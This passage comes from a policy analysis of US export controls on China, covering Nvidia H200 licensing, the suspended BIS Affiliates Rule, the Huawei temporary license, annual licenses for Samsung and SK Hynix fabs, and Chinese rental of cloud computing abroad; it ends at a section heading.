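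Huang argues that selling chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology, while a ban forces their domestic suppliers to improve. He also wants the revenue, and has put the value of China's AI market at $50 billion. Officials gave similar reasons for allowing the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump said they would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

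Critics told Reuters that the chips would speed up China's military modernization and erode the US lead in AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in January against selling them because sales would boost China's domestic chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang predicted nearly the opposite. Senator Elizabeth Warren told a hearing on December 3 that Huang had boosted profits by "putting America's national security at risk", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

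Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales was disappointing and did not cover what the April 2025 ban had cost it. From August 2025 to October 2026, its licensed sales of the H20 and H200 came to roughly $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, against charges of $4.9 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. Most of those charges came from the ban, so they are not evidence against lifting it. The government also gained little. Even if it had collected the full 25% on all $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's best quarter, it would have received $600 million.

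Huang was right that Chinese companies wanted American chips. By late October, the price of an H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than $900,000. But the companies could not buy freely. Their government allowed imports mainly for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. This let China use American chips to fill a gap without giving up its market, which left it much less dependent on them than Huang's argument requires.

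The critics' fears have not come true so far, because only tens of thousands of H200s are known to have reached the mainland. The critics can fairly reply that US policy deserves little credit for this. The administration had approved nearly 900,000 chips, and the January conditions would not have kept most of them out if China had agreed to take them. Counting only chips on the mainland also understates what Chinese companies gained, since they could use chips elsewhere remotely if they found a site with enough power.

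### A permission that needs two governments

By 2026 an H200 sale needed both a US export license and Chinese import approval, and the Chinese government had good reason to withhold its approval. The US government had restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, their substitutes in 2023 and the next substitute in 2025. It announced the 2025 restriction by letter, with no transition period. A Chinese official deciding in January 2026 whether to let companies build data centers around the H200 had to assume that supplies could stop again just as suddenly. It would make sense to accept a limited number of chips for training, which produces a model a company can keep, but not to rely on them for inference, which needs working chips every day. The limits China reportedly adopted in July closely match this approach.

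China's actions also fit motives other than fear that the US would reverse its policy. China wanted to build up its own chip industry and would have wanted to protect that industry's sales even if US policy had been steady. Chinese officials had raised suspicions about hidden features in the H20, and they may have withheld import approval as a bargaining tool in trade talks. The timing somewhat favors these explanations over fear of reversal. Between January and August 2026, China moved from a ban to limited imports although the US license review policy stayed the same. Chinese companies' growing need for computing power explains that change better than any new trust in the United States.

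Orders for another Nvidia product, however, suggest that protecting Chinese chipmakers is not the Chinese government's only aim. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US limits. If protection were the only aim, the government should object to such a large order too. But the companies have only placed orders, and the government could still block the deliveries. US rules could also change, since the H20 complied with the published limits until the letter of April 2025.

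The expectation of a reversal was therefore probably one reason for the import limits, but there is no good way to estimate how much it mattered. BIS changed the license review policy in a day, but the first chips took seven months to arrive, and Nvidia announced the end of shipments three months after that. A government that counts on revenue or influence from lifting a control needs the buyer's government to commit to letting the goods in. President Trump announced the H200 sales after talks with Xi, yet Chinese customs barred the chip within weeks, so either the talks produced no such commitment or China did not keep it.

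## Why suspend a control for a fixed term?

The United States and China have suspended some of their controls in parallel, each until an agreed date. The main American control suspended is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 and suspended six weeks later.

### How the Affiliates Rule works

Before the rule, BIS had to list a legally separate subsidiary to stop its listed parent from buying through it. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS complained of the effort of listing such firms one by one. It borrowed a solution from the Treasury Department, which has long applied sanctions to any firm at least half owned by sanctioned persons.

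Under the Affiliates Rule, Entity List restrictions apply to a foreign firm if listed parties own 50% or more of it. BIS adds their stakes together, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% held by another are enough. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, and Company C owns half of Company D. Both C and D are restricted, although the listed companies' combined indirect stake in D is only 25%.

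If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. For example, if a firm's 35% owner would get case-by-case review but its 15% owner faces a presumption of denial, the firm also faces a presumption of denial. The rule also covers firms owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by some sanctioned persons. It does not cover US firms, or firms that listed parties control but own less than half of, though BIS treats such control as a warning sign.

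Exporters must find out for themselves who owns their customers, because the government's screening list names only the listed parties. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't determine how much, it must resolve the doubt, find a license exception or apply for a license. BIS can penalize an exporter even for an honest mistake.

BIS expected the rule to add little paperwork, and later put the total at 245 license applications a year. Exporters described a much larger effect. Four days after the rule took effect, the National Foreign Trade Council, a lobby group whose board includes Oracle and Amazon, wrote to President Trump that the rule had immediately paused billions of dollars of exports, according to Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025). Both accounts could be right, because a company that is unsure who owns its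 customer may stop selling without applying for a license. But the council opposed the rule, and it also complained in the letter that the Commerce Department had slowed or halted its processing of applications, which would have delayed exports even without the rule.

### The Busan truce

BIS put the rule on public display on September 29, 2025, and made it effective the same day. The only relief was a temporary license that let certain transactions with affiliates continue until November 28.

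China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), the controls covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. On October 30 he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a truce. Both governments would lower tariffs, the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China would suspend its October controls.

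Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not BIS, announced the suspension of the BIS rule in a television interview on the day of the meeting, and the White House followed with a one-sentence fact sheet on November 1 (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). BIS then wrote the suspension into law, effective November 10.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the Affiliates Rule's changes from the regulations on November 10, 2025, and scheduled their return for November 10, 2026.

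### The wait for the extension

Bessent announced on September 23, 2026, again on television, that the two governments would extend the truce until January 10, 2027. He wanted time for a bigger deal but did not know whether two months would be enough, according to The Business Times' *US, China agree to extend trade truce by two months* (2026). China confirmed the extension five days later. An unnamed US official indicated that the suspension of the Affiliates Rule would run to the same date, but BIS published nothing until November 5. For those 43 days, the rule was still due to return on November 10 under the regulations.

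Lawyers told exporters to prepare for a rule they did not really expect to return. In October an article in the National Law Review (2026) said companies were "left to assume" that the suspension would continue. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) advised them to budget for ownership-screening software, rewrite their sales terms and start license applications for important customers. On October 28, Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) urged companies that had put off preparing during the suspension to move quickly.

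In October, an exporter with a December delivery to a customer half owned by a listed company had three options. It could ship early, apply for a license it probably wouldn't need, or do nothing and risk having to stop the delivery. It could have avoided this choice if BIS had published a new date in September.

It is unclear how much this cost. Law firms sell compliance advice and have a reason to stress the danger, so their alerts are weak evidence of what companies did. A later National Law Review article cites a former BIS official as saying that major companies were already changing their contracts ahead of January 10. Some of this work would be useful anyway, since the Treasury's sanctions require similar research into owners, but applications for licenses that nobody ends up needing are wasted.

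Drafting is unlikely to explain the delay, since BIS needed no public comment and the main change was to a date. The administration may have wanted to keep the threat in place until China formally extended its own suspensions, which it did on November 9, the day BIS's extension appeared in the Federal Register. Internal disputes may also have caused the delay, since Treasury and Commerce openly disagreed over chip controls that month. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. If the aim was leverage, the delay added little, because BIS can change its rules overnight. It could have published the extension in September and withdrawn it if China had gone back on the deal.

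### What China suspended

China's suspensions follow the same pattern. The table shows the main ones, with the Affiliates Rule for comparison, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Suspended measure | Issued | Suspended until | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 | Restrictions on firms that BIS has listed by name |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | January 10, 2027 | The license requirement of April 2025 for seven rare earths |
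| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | January 27, 2027 | General licensing, and a ban on sales to US military users |
| China's ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 US companies | April 2025 | January 2027 | A license application for each sale |

China imposed the ban on gallium and the other minerals in response to the Biden administration's chip controls of December 2024. These materials are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Under the suspended clause, China would in principle refuse to export them to the United States and would apply stricter checks to graphite. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institution,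 told VOA that China had suspended only the restrictions specific to the United States and had kept its export control system (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

China has also repealed some measures outright. According to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026), in November 2025 it ended its March measures against 15 US companies but only suspended its April measures against 16 others. China would have to make a new decision to cut off the 15 companies again, while the other 16 will lose access in January 2027 unless it decides otherwise.

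The ban on gallium has always been due to return 17 days after the other measures. In 2026 this gap gave Beijing time to see what Washington did before it had to decide. BIS extended its suspension on November 9, but a week later it announced its rule on rented computing power, which the Chinese government says breached the truce. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* observes that Beijing could have retaliated without any new restriction by letting its suspension of the gallium ban lapse. Beijing extended that suspension on November 24.

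Relations have worsened since then. The United States announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed. The Business Times reported in *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* that China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots on November 30. Neither government has changed the dates in the table.

### The case for suspension over repeal

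A government that suspends a control can easily keep it as a threat, because its officials have already written the rule and the other side has seen what it does. The return date also makes each side's restraint depend on the other's. China knows that if it lets its rare-earth controls return in January, the United States can let the Affiliates Rule return at the same time, and vice versa. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai told Bloomberg that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case of further chip controls.

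For the United States, suspending a rule has less advantage over repealing it than it seems, since BIS could repeal the Affiliates Rule today and bring it back next week. Suspension mainly changes who has to act. A suspended rule takes effect again at the deadline unless officials who want to keep the truce act first, whereas officials who want to bring back a repealed rule must publish a new one and take the blame for escalating.

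A threat works only if the other side expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding. In the simplest form, the condition is:

p × C > K

Here p is the probability the other side assigns to the control returning if it refuses the concession, C is the harm the control would do to that side, and K is the cost of the concession. If the control would cost China $10 billion and China puts the chance of its return at 40%, the expected cost is $4 billion. China should then accept a demand that costs it $3 billion.

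This leaves out the chance that the control returns even if China concedes. If that chance is q, the condition becomes:

(p − q) × C > K

If q is 20%, conceding lowers China's expected loss by only $2 billion, so China should refuse the same demand. A threat therefore needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible prospect of harm. Short renewals weaken that promise, because a government that gets only two months of relief has little reason to make a permanent concession.

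The probability p also depends on how much reimposition would hurt the side that threatens it. If the Affiliates Rule returned, American exporters would lose sales, and China would probably bring back its rare-earth controls. A threat to reimpose the rule over small violations is therefore hard to believe. By September 2026 China was meeting its commitment to buy soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and US officials said rare-earth deliveries were also behind. Washington extended the suspension anyway. Two months later Beijing extended its own suspension, despite a chip rule that it considered a breach.

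Both governments have also put pressure on each other in ways the suspensions do not cover. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China tightened export controls on drone parts for the United States in response to American telecommunications and homeland security measures, and that China's Commerce Ministry described this as restrained. The record is consistent with the suspended controls having deterred a full return to the trade war, but not lesser breaches. Even the absence of a full trade war may have another explanation, since Hindustan Times points out that Xi had his own reason to want calm, with a party leadership congress due in 2027.

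The harm C can shrink during a suspension because buyers can build up stocks and look for other suppliers. The Affiliates Rule may also lose force if listed companies use the time to sell their stakes down to 49%. China's near-monopoly on gallium will take longer to erode.

### Do threats work better than the measures themselves?

Research on economic sanctions offers some support for holding a measure in reserve. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 cases, most of them sanctions that governments had actually imposed, and judged 34% at least partly successful. Daniel Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that such a collection misses many of the successes, because a country that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before the sanctions start. The sanctions that governments do impose are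 therefore mostly aimed at countries that will not yield.

Drezner tested this on American attempts to change other countries' trade, labor and environmental policies. A significant share of the disputes ended at the threat stage, and the United States won larger concessions in those than in the ones where it imposed sanctions.

The largest dataset that includes threats is Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). Its expanded version covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a government threatened sanctions, imposed them or both (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014). Researchers coded the demands, costs and outcomes largely from news reports. In *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) fitted a bargaining model to data on such threats. They found that threats succeeded when the target depended economically on the country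 making them, which corresponds to a large C, but found no sign that threats worked by revealing how determined that country was.

A higher success rate for threats does not show that they are a better tool than imposed sanctions. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries with sanctions and 40 give in. It then imposes sanctions on 50 of the other 60 and wins concessions from 15. Threats succeeded 40% of the time and imposed sanctions 30%, but the government imposed sanctions only on countries that had already refused to give in. Also, fewer of the 40 would have given in if the government had a record of never carrying out its threats.

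Governments also tend to make the threats they expect to succeed, which raises the measured success rate. Private threats that work may never reach the newspapers, so a dataset built from news reports will miss some of them, which lowers the measured rate. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

The China case also differs from most of the cases behind these findings. Many of them were trade disputes in which a large economy pressured a smaller or friendly one that could do little harm in return. In his earlier book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that rivals concede less than allies because they expect further conflicts and fear that a concession now will weaken them later. His argument applies well to the United States and China.

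The best evidence in the Busan case that threats work is China's October 2025 rare-earth controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes them as a response to the Affiliates Rule, and most had yet to take effect when the United States agreed to suspend the rule. This fits Drezner's argument, with Washington as the side that conceded early. But the truce also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so it is impossible to say how much the rare-earth threat achieved alone.

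### Automatic return in the Iran nuclear deal

The best-known clause for automatically restoring suspended restrictions is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the agreement could complain that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions on a country it supports, but under this clause Britain, France or the United States could restore sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

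The clause did not keep Iran within the agreed nuclear limits, probably because of the term q. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran was suffering much of the punishment without having broken the agreement, so it had less to lose by breaking it. It began to exceed the limits in 2019.

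Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on August 28, 2025, less than two months before the clause was due to expire. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They were not satisfied with Iran's response, and the sanctions returned in late September. The return was automatic in law, but its effect still depended on governments that had opposed it, and Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions.

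The Affiliates Rule does not have that weakness, because BIS can enforce it directly against exporters. But it returns on a fixed date whether or not China has broken its promises, whereas the Iranian sanctions returned only after a complaint. A clause like the one in the Iran agreement would have spared American exporters the uncertainty of October 2026, but it would also have had to specify who may declare a breach. If either side could do so alone, as in the Iran agreement, China could have restored its controls on rare earths and gallium as soon as BIS issued the November rule.

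### Can a government trade away a security rule?

BIS justified the Affiliates Rule by finding that its old approach was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security. Six weeks later the government suspended the rule as part of a trade deal. Critics can argue that the government either traded away some security by suspending a necessary rule or exaggerated its original finding, since it could do without the rule for a year. Other governments may then be less willing to accept American security arguments when Washington asks them to adopt similar controls. China has also learned that retaliation can get a control suspended, which gives it a reason to retaliate against the next one.

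A defender of the suspension could reply that it benefited US security. The country's armed forces and chipmakers need rare earths and gallium, and a rule that closes one loophole but leads to the loss of those supplies could leave the country less secure overall. The suspension also left the restrictions on listed companies in place, and BIS can still list a dangerous subsidiary by name. On this view, "necessary" meant that the rule was worth the drawbacks BIS expected in September 2025, and China then made those drawbacks greater.

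This is a good defense of the decision to bargain, but it doesn't justify how BIS carried out the suspension. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, the suspension applies to the affiliates of all listed parties, wherever they are. The bargain with China gave no obvious reason to relax the rule for affiliates of companies listed for supplying Russia or Iran, although the Treasury's ownership rule still covers some of them.

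BIS also promised to keep evaluating the security risks from these affiliates during the suspension. By June 2026 the Federal Register's website showed 29 public comments on the rule, but BIS left it unchanged when it extended the suspension in November. A year was enough time to narrow the rule or explain why its full scope was needed. Either would have made it easier to believe that the rule was about security.

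## What happens when permission is temporary and has to be renewed?

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for everyone until a set date. It can also keep a control in force and exempt particular transactions or companies for a limited term. It did this for customers of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, and for chip factories in China owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

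### Huawei's 90-day license

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. Phone companies around the world were already running Huawei networks, and a sudden ban on US parts and software could have left them unable to repair them. Four days later BIS issued a temporary general license, which anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) that the license gave operators "time to make other arrangements" and gave the department time to decide on long-term measures.

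The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed companies to maintain networks already running under contracts signed by May 16 and to support Huawei phones already on sale. They could also tell Huawei about security flaws and work with it on standards for 5G mobile networks. Other exports to Huawei still needed a license, which officials would normally refuse.

BIS extended the license five times, usually close to the deadline.

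| Step | Published | New end date | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original license | May 22, 2019 | August 19, 2019 | Took effect four days after the listing |
| First extension | August 21, 2019 | November 18, 2019 | Took effect on the day the license was due to end |
| Second extension | November 20, 2019 | February 16, 2020 | Filed on the day the license was due to end |
| Third extension | February 18, 2020 | April 1, 2020 | Took effect three days before the license was due to end |
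| Fourth extension | March 12, 2020 | May 15, 2020 | Published 20 days before the license was due to end |
| Fifth extension | May 18, 2020 | August 13, 2020 | Published three days after the old end date |
| Removal | August 20, 2020 | None | Published a week after the license had lapsed |

The terms also varied in length. The third extension, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020), added only 45 days. The bureau added 44 more in March, then went back to 90 days in May.

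The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the temporary general license for Huawei when it first extended it. Companies had asked many questions about what the license covered, and BIS answered some of them in the new text. Tablets, smart watches and home routers counted as supported devices, but chipmaking equipment did not count as part of a network. Software updates could fix faults but not add functions. BIS also dropped the clause on 5G standards, which it now considered unnecessary, and required exporters to get a signed statement from Huawei about how it would use the goods. The second extension changed nothing of substance except the date, according to *Commerce Department Extends the Temporary General License for Huawei* (Tzinova, 2019).

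Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross justified that extension by citing the needs of carriers serving "some of the most remote areas of the United States". Small rural carriers had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap, and most could not afford to replace it. They kept their networks running under the license and asked Congress for help. Congress created a program to pay for replacements in March 2020 but did not provide the $1.9 billion for it until December, four months after the license ended. Neither more renewals nor an earlier deadline would have solved the carriers' lack of money.

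Huawei had to adapt sooner because the license did not cover phones that went on sale after May 16, 2019. It launched its Mate 30 phone that September without Google's apps and put more effort into its own operating system and app store. It also stocked up on chips.

In May 2020, the Commerce Department said it expected the license's fifth extension to be the last. Its Bureau of Industry and Security let the license lapse on August 13. International Trade Insights' *U.S. Adds 38 New Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2020) reports that the bureau announced this in a Federal Register notice the following week. That notice, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020), replaced the license with a narrower permission, mainly for work on security flaws.

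A license issued for 90 days had lasted almost 15 months. A carrier that rushed to replace its network before the first deadline would have spent the money a year early, while one that expected a renewal each time would have been right five times in a row. The renewals therefore made the deadline less believable, although telling companies that the last renewal was coming probably helped. The government gave up little by renewing, because the license only kept old equipment working.

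### The Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

A chip factory is harder to exempt in this way because it needs new machines as well as repairs. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, BIS gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permission to keep equipping their Chinese factories.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the two Korean companies' validated end user status, which let them bring in American equipment indefinitely, according to Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). In *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), BIS presented the change as a way to secure supply chains with South Korea. TSMC later received the same status for its plant in Nanjing.

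The Trump administration ended the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) appeared on September 2, 2025 and took effect 120 days later, on December 31. It removed validated end-user status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and from a factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC lost its status on the same day. The only reason given in the rule is a decision by a committee of several departments. In a press release, the bureau said that the status gave the companies an advantage over US manufacturers, according to Global Sanctions' *US amends EARs for foreign-owned semiconductor fabrication plants in China* (2025). That argument is more about fair competition than security. The bureau added that it would license what the companies needed to run their existing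 factories, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade them.

BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. But shortly before the deadline, it approved a year's worth of shipments at once for Samsung and SK Hynix, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports. TSMC got a similar license. These annual licenses limit how much equipment can be shipped as well as for how long.

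In early November 2026, SK Hynix was negotiating a license for the equipment it would need to keep Dalian running in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). By December 5, no decision on 2027 had become public for any of the three companies, and the current licenses had less than four weeks left.

### Investment under annual licenses

Annual licenses have not stopped the Korean companies from investing. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports that both companies plan to make denser NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Chipmakers increase its density by stacking more layers of memory cells. Samsung's factory in Xi'an, which makes about 40% of the company's NAND, is moving from about 200 layers to 286. Samsung aims to process 5,000 wafers a month there with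 the new technology in December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027, a full year after its license ends.

SK Hynix makes 192-layer chips at Dalian and wants to reach at least 240 layers, which seems to conflict with BIS's stated policy against upgrades. One Reuters source said SK Hynix has permission for up to 240 layers, so BIS may apply the policy less strictly than its wording suggests. Samsung says its upgrade complies with US rules and adds no capacity. Reuters could not find out which machines BIS had licensed.

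SK Hynix also wanted to put more machines into an empty part of its second Dalian plant. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, offered to build two factories in New York State for about $45 billion if Washington approved the equipment. SK Hynix argued that filling an existing room was not the same as building a new factory. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, held to the policy against expansion. The department neither approved nor formally refused the licenses.

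Solidigm gave up the New York site in early December, according to The Jakarta Post's *SK Hynix drops plans for $45b chip factory in New York* (2026). The project had other problems besides the licenses. NAND prices had fallen in November, a federal tax credit was about to expire, and SK Hynix had put off selling shares in Solidigm. The episode is also weak evidence about one-year terms, because SK Hynix wanted permission to expand, and BIS could have refused that to a company with open-ended status too. The lack of a formal refusal more clearly did damage, because it kept the company redrafting applications for months.

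### What the change of terms can show

The factories' permission went from annual to open-ended and back to annual in a little over three years. This looks like a good natural experiment, because the companies, the plants and the type of equipment stayed the same. If annual terms discourage investment, the companies should have invested more between October 2023 and August 2025 than before or after.

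BIS changed what the permission allowed as well as how long it lasted. Since 2026 the companies have faced quantity limits and a policy against upgrades, and those restrictions could reduce investment even if each license lasted ten years. The first annual period was also much shorter than the time it takes to plan a factory, and the companies may have expected a renewal throughout. Demand for memory changed a great deal as well. Prices rose from late 2025, partly because of AI data centers, and higher prices would encourage investment under almost any license.

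Changes in market share don't clearly show how much the licensing rules hurt Samsung and SK Hynix. Their Chinese rival, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), raised its share of China's NAND market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. The Straits Times attributes part of the Korean companies' losses to the rules. But the combined share of all other suppliers fell from 16% to 11%, a much larger proportional loss. YMTC's growth was evidently hurting companies whether or not they depended on these annual licenses, and the rules may explain only a small part of that growth.

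The history shows that the stated length of a permission is a poor guide to how long it will last. The open-ended status lasted 26 months after BIS widened it, while Huawei's customers had a 90-day license for more than 13 months. A company therefore has to estimate how likely the government is to continue a permission, whatever its stated length.

### The case for and against short terms

Governments like short terms because they can reassess at each renewal. Officials can see what a factory has received and what it wants next, and they can tighten the conditions without announcing a revocation. BIS did this when it rewrote the Huawei license in August 2019. A renewal date also gives the government continuing leverage, which is considerable over Samsung because so much of its NAND comes from Xi'an.

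As with the suspended Affiliates Rule, the expiry date mainly changes who has to act. Officials can end a permission by doing nothing, which makes it easier to be strict with a company from an allied country. But a permission can also lapse because officials are busy or cannot agree.

The companies object that they plan factories over years. How much an annual term hurts depends on how confident they are of renewal. Suppose a machine costs $100 million, would earn $30 million a year for five years, and can run only while its owner has permission. With permission guaranteed for all five years it earns $150 million. If the owner has permission for the first year and expects a 90% chance of renewal each year after that, the expected earnings are:

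30 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ $123 million

The machine is still worth buying. At a 70% chance of renewal, expected earnings fall to about $83 million, and the machine is no longer worth buying. The example leaves out interest and overstates how fast a refusal would take effect, because a factory can run its installed machines until it needs a part it cannot get. But it suggests that annual terms do little harm to a company that trusts the government to renew, which could be why Samsung has planned past the end of its license.

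Leverage can also shrink. If the companies respond to the risk by investing elsewhere, their Chinese factories become less valuable to them, and so does permission to supply those factories. A NAND plant that is allowed to buy spare parts but not better machines falls behind its competitors even if BIS renews its license every year. Some of its customers would then probably turn to YMTC, which US controls are meant to hold back.

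### Between annual and open-ended

A government could keep its yearly review and still let companies plan more than a year ahead, for example by setting a **fixed wind-down period** during which a company refused renewal may continue. In the example above, with a 70% chance of renewal, a one-year wind-down raises expected earnings from $83 million to $106 million because each refusal takes effect a year later. The machine is once again worth buying, even though the government is just as likely to refuse renewal.

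The 120 days before the 2025 revocation worked somewhat like a wind-down period. They gave BIS and the companies time to arrange new licenses, and the factories apparently never went without permission. But 120 days would not have been enough to move production out of China. How long a wind-down should last depends on how long it takes to build the alternative, which is years for a chip factory or a rural phone network. The government could limit the risk by allowing only maintenance during that time, as it did for Huawei's networks.

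**Rolling notice** has a similar effect. BIS could grant permission for two years and add another year at each annual review, so that a company in good standing always had at least a year left. But the government would have to wait to end the permission if it changed its mind, and the company could stock up in the meantime. BIS would probably want an exception for emergencies, such as evidence that equipment was reaching the Chinese military, though if it defined emergencies broadly, the notice would give companies little assurance.

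With **renewal by default**, permission would continue unless BIS objected by a set date, perhaps six months before expiry. This would have helped Huawei's customers in August and November 2019, when they learned about extensions at the last moment. It would also help SK Hynix now, because the company would already know whether it could maintain Dalian in 2027. The risk is that a permission continues after it has stopped serving its purpose because nobody in the government objected in time. BIS could reduce that risk by automatically renewing only the permission for maintenance and requiring a new decision for upgrades.

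None of these designs would bind BIS tightly, because it could repeal the notice period as quickly as any other rule. Companies would have to judge the promise by how well BIS had kept earlier ones. It has a fairly good record on formal end dates: it let the Huawei license run to the end of each term, and it kept to the 120 days in 2025. It has been much worse at telling companies in good time what would happen next.

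## How do the rules reach computing power rented abroad?

Huawei's customers and the Korean factories needed permission because American goods had to cross a border to reach them. A company that rents computing power receives no goods. It sends data to chips in someone else's data center and gets back results, which may include a trained AI model. Until November 2026, this difference appeared to let Chinese companies use chips they were not allowed to buy.

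### How the gap arose

BIS had advised cloud companies that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. Its reasoning, as quoted by WilmerHale, was that the supplier "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company needed a US license to put advanced chips in its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could import the same chips without one and apparently rent them to the Chinese company.

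In June 2026 BIS confirmed that the license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries still applied worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS had addressed rentals only with a warning, in a May 2025 policy statement described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It told suppliers to be suspicious if a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies. BIS said it worried that the models could serve weapons programs or military intelligence, so a supplier that could rule out those uses apparently remained free to sell.

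The best-known company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a data center operator based in Singapore. Singapore's police and customs have been investigating it since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that the US government blacklisted several Megaspeed affiliates in November 2026.

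### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would have remote access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad, or 32% of its total computing power of 8.8 million. For 2026 its figures were 1 million out of 4.6 million, or 22%. The institute counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article based on the South China Morning Post. The institute was calling for tighter limits on cloud access at the time, so its forecast probably assumes the limits would not be tightened.

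ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in April 2026 that rented capacity was more than a third of China's total computing power. By November it had a new model and put the share at about a fifth, as *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains. The change comes at least partly from the method, so it isn't evidence that Chinese companies rented less. ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s. This share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

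All these numbers are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100s. The top of that range is nearly twice the institute's estimate of all the computing power China had in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists remote access and smuggling as the two largest sources of error in its count. "Nearly a third" is a reasonable guess, but the government wrote its rule without knowing how large the rental business was.

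### What triggers the license requirement

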